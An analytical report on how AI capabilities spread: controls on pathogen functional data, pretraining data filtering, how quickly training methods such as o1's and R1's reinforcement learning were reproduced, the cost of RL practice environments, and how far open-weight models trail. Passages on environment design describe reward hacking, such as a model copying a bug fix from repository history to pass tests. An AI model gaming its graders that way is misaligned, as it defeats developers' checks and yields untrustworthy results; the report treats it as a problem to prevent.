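Specialist biological models can learn from the enormous numbers of genetic and protein sequences in public databases, but a sequence alone may not reveal what an organism can do. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that the most sensitive data are functional measurements, which link a virus's sequence to properties such as how easily it spreads. These properties are hard to predict from genes alone because cells and organisms are so complex, so researchers have to measure them in the laboratory.

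One proposal would set five levels of control for biological data. Most data would stay at the lowest level, with no restrictions. Controls would be tighter for general data on viruses, then for data on animal diseases, then for measurements concerning viruses that infect people. They would be strictest for data on changes that could make a virus with pandemic potential more dangerous. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code on a secure computing system and take away only results that someone had checked. The proposal mainly covers new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public, and it would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak so scientists could share data quickly.

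Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their ranking rests on an untested assumption that models need functional measurements to learn dangerous properties. Some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can infer dangerous properties in this way, the need for functional measurements will be less of a barrier, and the levels will need revision.

Developers have also tried leaving hazardous data out of training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that such safeguards matter particularly for biological models because these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tests involving the excluded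 kinds of virus.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested exclusion more systematically by training otherwise identical protein models with and without viral data. Exclusion made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, though much of it came from a single family of viruses. The effect did not last when someone with the excluded data trained the model further on it. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to design a dangerous virus.

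Excluding data has worked somewhat better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed from a model's training data text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model's general ability did not suffer, and it resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining, though this protection is not permanent.

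The barrier is access to the data, so leaving data out of a model's training set does little to stop an actor who can get it elsewhere. It may still stop a small group that lacks the data or doesn't know which data it needs. Controls on functional measurements could keep out more actors, because a group without a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the measurements, though a state with its own laboratories could.

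### How quickly public data has followed

Public web data has caught up with private data within months, at least where anyone can compare them. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 without its training data. In December, Su and colleagues at Nvidia reported a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, that scored 70.3% on MMLU against 65.3% for Meta's model. Its average over ten tests was only half a point higher, so the two were about equal overall. This suggests that Meta's data advantage eroded in about five months. But Nvidia is not a typical outsider, and slightly less than half of the training text came from the data set it published. Meta was also not the leader at the time, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can compare public data with theirs.

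Even a longer delay might make little difference to a follower. Patel and Han's results imply that improvements in public data reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a developer whose web data is a year ahead of the public sets would save about a third of its compute.

Public substitutes for private data are weaker outside English web text. The LLM-jp-4 team gathered Japanese text as broadly as it could and prioritized quantity, and smaller languages have less text to gather. No public collection can replace users' reactions to a company's current model, though a developer trying to catch up can build a somewhat worse model without them. There may be no substitute for functional measurements of dangerous viruses. How long that barrier lasts depends on what laboratories publish and whether models learn to predict the same properties from sequences.

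## Training methods and how long they stay secret

Two developers can train on the same public text with the same number of chips and get very different models because their training methods differ. The leading companies keep most of their methods secret, but in the best-documented recent case the secret lasted only about four months.

### What a recipe contains

*Olmo 3* describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. The recipe starts with the model's design. In three of every four layers, for example, each token can draw on only the previous 4,096 tokens, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

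Some training settings are hard to guess. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It peaked twice as high in the model with 32 billion parameters as in the one with 7 billion, which the developers call unintuitive. The larger model also processed twice as much text per step, which partly offset the difference.

Developers choose the order of the training data as well as its mixture. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion with a lot of mathematics and code, then another 100 billion that included many long documents. Post-training began with worked examples, then used pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning.

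Leading companies used to publish much more about their training methods. OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3 was detailed enough for Meta to base OPT-175B on it. When DeepSeek compared its R1 model with models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had to leave those models' designs and parameter counts blank.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) and published graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and more time to reason. It did not explain how the RL worked. Users could read only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full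 version.

Outsiders had to guess. Observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step examples produced by people, according to CSET.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and described a method that needed very few such examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1, and the two models performed almost equally in competitive programming. R1 was somewhat behind on difficult science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and far behind on short factual ones (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek matched o1 in the subjects where RL helps most, but not in general knowledge, which probably depends more on pretraining.

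The extra training was cheap for a developer that already had a good base model. DeepSeek estimated that it took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million usually quoted for its base model, V3. Neither dollar figure includes salaries, and the $294,000 also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Even so, many companies could have afforded this training in 2024 if they had known how to do it.

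### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), was already public. Its researchers had described it in 2024, before o1 came out. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and a grader scores each one. In mathematics, an attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

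advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely. A rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If only one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

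If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The practice questions therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts, in which a model that solves a question 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding even once.

Two other parts of the algorithm keep the model from changing too fast. One compares how likely an attempt is under the updated model with how likely it was under the version that produced it, and gives no further credit once the ratio passes a limit. The other is a small penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek found that setting this ratio limit too low made the model worse, while setting it too high could make training unstable. The training run for R1-Zero, the first version of R1, took 10,400 steps and about 5.3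 million attempts.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final score from a partly finished answer. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and compute that the second model would need. But GRPO was not essential. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most open software, and nearly as well when λ was 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that plain PPO with λ set to 1 beat DeepSeek's result for a model of the same size in a tenth of the training steps. A team that had tried PPO with the default setting could easily have concluded that the approach didn't work.

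### Why the order of the stages mattered

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, with no worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then used RL on problems that simple rules could grade. Next it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that had led to correct answers, and finished with RL on a wider range of tasks. The first stage made the model worse at mathematics, with an AIME score of only 59.0%. The next three stages raised the score to 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. A team that judged the method by its first stage might have abandoned it.

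In the last stage, a second model graded answers for helpfulness, which made reward hacking possible, so DeepSeek used these grades only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, explains that this kind of grading is workable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

DeepSeek also described some of its failures. Grading each step of the reasoning did not improve results enough to justify the extra compute, and a search method inspired by the Go-playing system AlphaGo did not scale up well. RL also failed to help two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. But *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions another team's 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME after similar training. A failure with one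 base model evidently doesn't rule out success with another.

### Erosion times for methods

DeepSeek's first account of R1 was incomplete. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University wrote in *DAPO* (2025) that the account concealed key details and that other teams were struggling to reproduce the results. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in one experiment, scored 50% on AIME against DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps, and released their code and data. A later version of DeepSeek's paper gave many of the missing settings. In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (2026) extended RL without worked examples to a model with a trillion parameters, about one and a half times as many as V3.

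The table gives the interval from the first public evidence of a result to the first known match by another developer.

| Result | First evidence | First public method | First known match | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | May 2020, without code or data | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 2 years |
| AlphaFold 2's protein predictions | Late 2020 | July 2021 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (close, but less accurate) | About 7 months |
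| o1's reasoning | September 2024 | January 2025 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| R1-Zero's method on a 32-billion-parameter model | January 2025 | March 2025, with code and data | *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, March 2025 | 2 months |
| R1-Zero's method at full size or larger | January 2025 | January 2025, in outline | *Ring-Zero*, July 2026 at the latest | Up to 18 months |

Some of these intervals reflect factors other than secrecy. GPT-3's method was largely public from the start, so the two years mostly reflect the cost and difficulty of the work. The interval in the last row may reflect chips and incentives more than know-how, since few developers had both the hardware and a reason to repeat R1-Zero at full size.

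AlphaFold 2 and o1 are better tests of how long training methods stay secret. According to Epoch AI, the academic team behind RoseTTAFold knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. The papers describing the two systems came out on the same day. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute and scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

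Four months may overstate how long o1's training method stayed secret. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released before the end of 2024, scored 50% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for the early version of o1 that OpenAI released first. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If this is true, the method stayed secret from the public for four months, but a rival with first-rate researchers worked it out almost immediately. However, OpenAI must have had o1 for some time before announcing it in September, so its real lead was longer than these figures suggest.

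We can't calculate how long large-scale RL for agents stayed secret without knowing when a leading company first got it to work. When DeepSeek published R1, the model could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because grading each attempt took too long. The K2 Team's 2026 release covers this kind of training, so a detailed public recipe appeared within two years of R1.

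### How methods spread

In 2022 Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He concluded that compute had been the main obstacle for developers trying to catch up, followed by expertise. Money could replace some of the expertise. He estimated that only the top three to seven AI developers had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes and might need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

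Methods were not much of an obstacle at the time, because developers published most of them. They also published data sets, smaller models and software, which made later models easier to build. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, most developers with a model like GPT-3 had built it through their own incremental research until Meta released OPT-175B. After that, replication and open publication became the main route.

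Learning what GPT-3 could do helped followers most. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models would improve. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, because once one company succeeds, others know that the effort is worthwhile. Followers can learn this without effort, and a company can hardly prevent it while selling the product.

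A product's behaviour can also reveal something about how it was trained. OpenAI published examples of o1's reasoning, in which the model corrected its own mistakes and tried new approaches, and graphs linking its scores to RL. Rivals could infer what kind of training to try and what success should look like, but not the settings or the order of the stages. The early guess about examples produced by people suggests how easily they could go wrong.

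Independent discovery seems to have mattered less for GPT-3. Cottier estimated that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six months to find the same results, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Independent discovery is harder to rule out for R1, since DeepSeek had published GRPO before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. DeepSeek's pretraining data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have taught its base model something indirectly. To test whether RL depended on this, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the standard version. The basic method therefore works without o1's outputs, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek would have tried it on such a scale without o1's example. Methods also spread when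 researchers change employers, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much this contributed.

Cottier thought it 70% likely that the top three developers would publish less, and o1 is a clear example. Methods have therefore become a barrier in a way that they were not for GPT-3. But replication no longer has to start with pretraining, because researchers can download a base model and concentrate on the new method. Cottier was 85% confident that no university or very small company had built a model like GPT-3 on its own. By April 2025, groups at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had tried to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour in small models, and in May *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed such projects.

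### What a fully open recipe can achieve

*Olmo 3* is a stricter test of public knowledge, because its developers did their own pretraining and released everything. Training the main 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, including about 47 days of pretraining, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developers then produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing the best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips. This extension used about 113,000 chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero.

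Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME and 78.1% on the 2025 exam. Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size that trained on about six times as many tokens, scored 80.8% and 70.9%. A model built with a fully public recipe had therefore matched o1 on AIME by December 2025, 15 months after OpenAI's announcement. But Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5% on the difficult science questions, compared with 77.3% for o1 and 67.3% for Qwen 3. It also trained partly on the outputs of stronger models, so its success is not due to published methods alone.

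The $2.75 million doesn't cover the research behind the recipe, which the developers worked out on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. They write that they had to run several experiments to find the right post-training settings for each new base model, because the theory of RL is less developed than that of pretraining. They also lost at least one of the five days of the original RL run to technical instability.

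Open data also lets researchers check whether a method works. Most public RL experiments start from open-weight models whose training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, RL with meaningless scores can improve test results as much as RL with correct scores. This is a reason for caution about the reproductions of R1-Zero that began with Qwen models. Olmo 3's developers removed test questions from their RL data and released a version of the model for this kind of experiment.

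### What the public accounts leave out

The biggest gap in public knowledge is how to keep RL stable on very large models. The fully open evidence from Olmo 3 only covers models up to 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* and the K2 Team's work on a 375-billion-parameter model have greatly extended the public record in 2026, but leading companies may train on many more tasks and for much longer, and they don't publish how they keep such runs stable.

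Published accounts also leave out details of data mixtures. DeepSeek listed the number of RL questions of each type, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, but gave only a general description of V3's pretraining data. In the later version of its paper, DeepSeek announced the release of the fine-tuning and RL data but left a placeholder instead of a web address.

Accounts of failed attempts are even rarer, though they could save other developers from repeating them. DeepSeek's account covers a few ideas in a few paragraphs, and OpenAI has published nothing similar for o1.

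It is unclear whether the gap between public and private training methods is narrowing. Public work on reasoning went from models with 32 billion parameters to models with a trillion in 16 months, so outsiders have largely caught up with what leading companies were doing in late 2024. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved unusually fast since early 2026, and outsiders are still guessing why. The erosion time for that improvement can't be measured yet, because nobody outside the company is known to have reproduced it.

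How long a training method stays secret depends largely on whether followers keep publishing. The public learned how to train a reasoning model because DeepSeek chose to explain its method. Baidu opened up one of its models partly in response to DeepSeek's success, but Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta has backed away from its commitment to openness. If the strongest followers stop publishing, each new developer will have to work out the next method for itself, even if several rivals already know it.

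## Practice tasks for reinforcement learning

A developer that knows how to do RL still needs tasks for its model to practise on. Pretraining can start from the public web, but there is no comparable stock of tasks with reliable graders. Kourabi and Patel (2026) note in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that somebody has to build most of these tasks from scratch.

### A repository with a failing test

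Suppose an open-source calendar program crashes on 29 February. Its programmers fix the bug and add a test for that date. To turn this into a practice task, an engineer restores the program's code repository to the version just before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated software copy of a computer. The container and the actions the model can take make up the RL environment. The task consists of an instruction and a grader.

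The model receives a description of the bug. It can open files, edit them, run commands and read error messages. It might trigger the crash, trace it to a function that always gives February 28 days, change the function and run the program again. When the model finishes, the grader runs the new test, which failed at the start, and the older tests that passed at the start. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

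The model tries the same task many times, each time in a fresh container. GRPO or a similar algorithm then uses the scores to make the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts.

Other environments are copies of software such as Excel, Airbnb and Bloomberg's financial terminal, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026. In the Airbnb copy, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

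Many office tasks have no single right answer, so an expert has to write a marking scheme. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, described how this works for legal tasks. Lawyers from leading firms outline a case based on their own work, and AI models help fill in the emails and documents. The lawyers then write questions about the case and list what a good answer must contain.

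### What makes a task useful

The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about preventing reward hacking. In the calendar example, the model might copy the programmers' fix from the repository's history or from the web. An engineer can delete the history and block web access, but then has to read high-scoring attempts to look for other loopholes. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

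Professional developers often miss such loopholes. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their repository logs. Even widely used tasks can be faulty. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of repair tasks, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

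A task must also suit the model's ability, since GRPO needs both successes and failures to learn from. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance that the group contains both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term pⁿ is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. For a success rate of 2%, the chance of a mixed group is about 15% with eight attempts and 73% with 64. The larger group uses eight times as much compute and is about five times as likely to give the model something to learn from. If the success rate is only 0.1%, the chance of a mixed group is only 6% even with 64 attempts.

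This is why several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer may still include some tasks that the model never solves at first, since it may learn to solve them later in training. But a success rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so it helps to have a person solve it first. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer might replace the task with a harder one.

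The value of a task therefore depends on the model being trained. A model with a 10% success rate will get a mix of successes and failures in eight attempts 57% of the time, while a much weaker model may learn nothing from the same task. Tasks that have become too easy for the leader may suit a follower, but the follower can't make full use of the leader's newest tasks until it has a good enough base model.

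### What tasks cost

Most of the interviewees who discussed prices put the cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, a figure that also appears in Kourabi and Patel. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000, which adds $1,000 per task if spread over 300 tasks. Two founders independently said a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use.

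By mid-2026 the range had widened. Foody told Sequoia Capital that Mercor's tasks cost from $50 to $10,000, and gave $2,000 as an example for a law task. Much of that is pay for experts. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before the vendor adds any profit. In China, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a record of real user behaviour cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) in November, and a record of complex work done with several tools cost about 10,000 yuan. These prices are only roughly comparable with Mercor's, because they are for records rather than complete tasks with graders.

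The interviewees considered quality control the main bottleneck. One founder said that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may have a language model do the work. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order for training data that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end of the chain got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully made and the rest was padding. Chinese buyers now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

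### A budget for 10,000 tasks

At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million to $20 million. The compute to train on them costs another $24 million, at the usual estimate of $2,400 per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the source of that estimate, assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million. With 64 attempts, one training run costs $480 per task, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400.

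The estimate is a forecast by a company that sells RL tasks, and several of its assumptions are on the high side. The price of $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, so it includes any profit. With groups of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1, the cost would be $600 per task. Foody said Mercor had trained an open-weight model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks for about $500,000 in compute, or $280 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

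The table compares this example with the 10,000-task budget and with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments over a year. *The Information* reported those discussions in September 2025, according to Barber and Denain. The compute figure in the first row is Foody's, and the others assume $2,400 per task.

| | Number of tasks | Cost of tasks | Training compute |
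|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's example, at $200 to $2,000 per task | 1,800 | $0.4 to $3.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Budget for 10,000 tasks | 10,000 | $2 to $20 million | $24 million |
| Anthropic's reported plan, at $2,000 per task | 500,000 | $1 billion | $1.2 billion |

Many companies that could never pay for a frontier pretraining run could afford the 10,000-task budget of $26 million to $44 million. Only a few could spend $1 billion a year on tasks. A company spending that much would probably favour expensive, exclusive tasks. If Anthropic instead bought five million tasks at $200 each, training on them would cost $12 billion at the same rate per task.

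A state could easily afford the smaller budget, and a rich state could afford the larger one. A state could also order its own cyber units or weapons laboratories to write tasks that no vendor sells. It would have difficulty controlling the quality of the tasks, especially if experienced vendors refused to work for it.

A small group with a few million dollars can't afford 10,000 tasks at these prices, but it could pay for something like Mercor's example and get a large improvement in one field. If the group starts from a good open-weight model, the tasks might cost several times as much as the compute.

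### Spending in late 2026

It is unclear whether Anthropic spent $1 billion. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Starting from $50 million, that would be $150 million to $250 million. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes from May 2026, reports that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including over $1 million on some individual environments.

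The market has grown quickly since then. Foody said that some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such customer would spend $1.2 billion a year. Mercor's total revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which suggests that either the average price is well below $2,000 or few customers buy that much for long. Still, about 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of the year came from developers of general-purpose models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the AI training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion a year.

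These revenues include other work, such as grading a model's answers, so they overstate spending on environments. Even so, a budget of $1 billion a year now seems plausible for a leading developer. The amount a company must spend to keep up with the leaders has therefore been rising, even as cheap tasks have become easier to get.

### Buying, downloading or generating tasks

Vendors save followers a lot of work by selling the same tasks to several customers. Foody said Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made data sets, which newer AI companies tend to prefer. Anthropic may also be making tasks cheaper for its competitors. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies partly to lower prices through competition.

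American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though nobody has published a separate figure for RL environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from the vendor Surge "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, but they offer no test of this, such as a comparison with a model trained without them. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

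Some environments are free. Prime Intellect, a company, runs the Environments Hub, where people share environments as programmers share code on GitHub. The Hub includes well-known tests, textbook questions and AI research tasks. Will Brown of Prime Intellect explained in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that an environment built to test a model can also be used to train it. Any public test with an automatic grader could therefore be used as a practice task. Brown thinks most large companies already have engineers who could use the platform, although he has a commercial interest in saying so. The leaks in Xiaomi's environments show that a newcomer still has to check the environments it downloads.

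Software can also generate tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. It kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, and used a language model to work out how to install each program. It then ran the tests with and without the fix, and kept a task only if the fix made the failing tests pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, creates tasks by inserting bugs into working programs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, so automatic construction can already supply enough tasks for a strong developer, and the barrier has mostly gone for repair tasks like the calendar example.

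*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from fixing software to training models. Its pipeline, RSI-Craft, collected papers from seven leading AI conferences over three years, along with tests from a public evaluation platform. It searched titles and abstracts for signs of a new data set or test, and an AI agent checked whether each candidate included usable data, which left 547 candidates. For each one, an agent found the data, worked out how to score answers, installed the software and checked that the scoring ran. The pipeline discarded tests with fewer than 50 examples and split some others into separate tasks, leaving 315 that worked.

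Two further filters reduced these to 281. One removed tests that needed special infrastructure or gave unstable scores, including those on which an AI grader gave inconsistent verdicts. The other compared a small base model with the stronger GPT-5-mini. It dropped a test if their scores were less than ten percentage points apart, or if both scored above 80% or both scored below 20%. In each finished environment, an agent has to train a small model to do better on the test.

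This is good evidence that AI agents can do much of the work of building environments, at least where somebody has already published the data and a way to score answers. But three years of papers yielded only a few hundred tasks, nearly a third of them general question answering. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on stronger models' successful attempts in these environments, which made the smaller models much better at this work. They did not use the environments for RL, where a flaw in the grader would have mattered more because the model could have learned to exploit it.

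Foody argued that people are still essential for most tasks at the frontier, because a model can't reliably mark work at the limit of its own ability. If Anthropic's Fable wrote the marking scheme for its own improvement, perhaps half the criteria would be wrong. His company, Mercor, makes its money from human experts, but the argument is sensible. Foody allowed for one important exception, which is that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. Developers behind the frontier can therefore do without many of the experts that leading developers have to hire, as long as they have access to a stronger model.

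Another exception is cybersecurity, where one agent can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome provides the score. People still have to design realistic systems, but they don't need to grade every attempt. The barrier may therefore be unusually low for cybersecurity, which is one of the most dangerous capabilities.

### Tasks that remain hard to get

The leading developers keep many of their best tasks to themselves. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Producing tasks in-house avoids the vendor's profit margin and keeps a company's training priorities secret. It also suits subjects such as AI research, where the developer's own staff are the experts. Most environment start-ups keep their products private and serve a few customers under exclusive contracts.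 Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to turn the start-ups' private code into tasks.

Vendors also have know-how that a follower can't copy from a finished environment. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) cites a count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. He argues that years of feedback from AI developers taught these companies what works. For one set of office tasks, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms. Dagher wants to restrict sales to China, so he has a reason to stress how hard vendors are to replace. But the complaints about padded data in China support his view that the skill is scarce. According to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese developers find that building environments themselves is usually better.

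Long tasks will probably be the most persistent barrier in office work and software. Foody said developers mostly don't yet train agents on tasks that take over ten hours, and that the next tasks should be equivalent to 100 or even 1,000 hours of human work. If an expert spends 100 hours on each task at $150 an hour, 10,000 tasks will cost $150 million in pay alone. Agents also need more time for each attempt at a long task. Gao and colleagues gave agents up to five hours in RSI-Craft's environments. If an attempt occupies one chip for that long at $3 an hour, 64 attempts cost $960, and the model may get only one score from each.

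Laboratory biology is more expensive still. Kourabi and Patel write that one experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at a single task would cost $32,000 and require a laboratory. Written questions and simulations are much cheaper to practise on, but they can't show whether a procedure would work in a real laboratory.

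## Starting from another developer's model

A developer can avoid many of these barriers by building on a model that another developer has trained. The developer can download an open-weight model and train it further, or use distillation, which means collecting answers from a stronger model, often through a paid service, and training its own model on them.

### What a download provides

Developers who download a model's weights get the result of pretraining without needing the chips, text or engineers to do it themselves. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If an H100 runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, that is about 6.7 million chip-hours, or $20 million at $3 an hour. This excludes failed runs and experiments, which those developers also avoid paying for.

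Developers usually release the post-trained version of a model as well. Anyone who builds on it benefits from the developer's private data, secret methods and expensive practice tasks without seeing them.

A group that starts from another developer's model still needs chips to run it, engineers who can adapt it, and data or practice tasks for any skill the group wants to add. Hardware is becoming a bigger problem as open-weight models grow. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, which would take 560 chips and cost about $40,000 a day. Methods that train only a small set of added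 weights need far fewer chips.

Serving a model to the public takes much more computing capacity than running it privately. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A small group working only for itself could manage with one cluster or choose a smaller model.

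### How far open-weight models trail

A simple way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to count the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag depends on the test. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October and about seven months for a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly in September.

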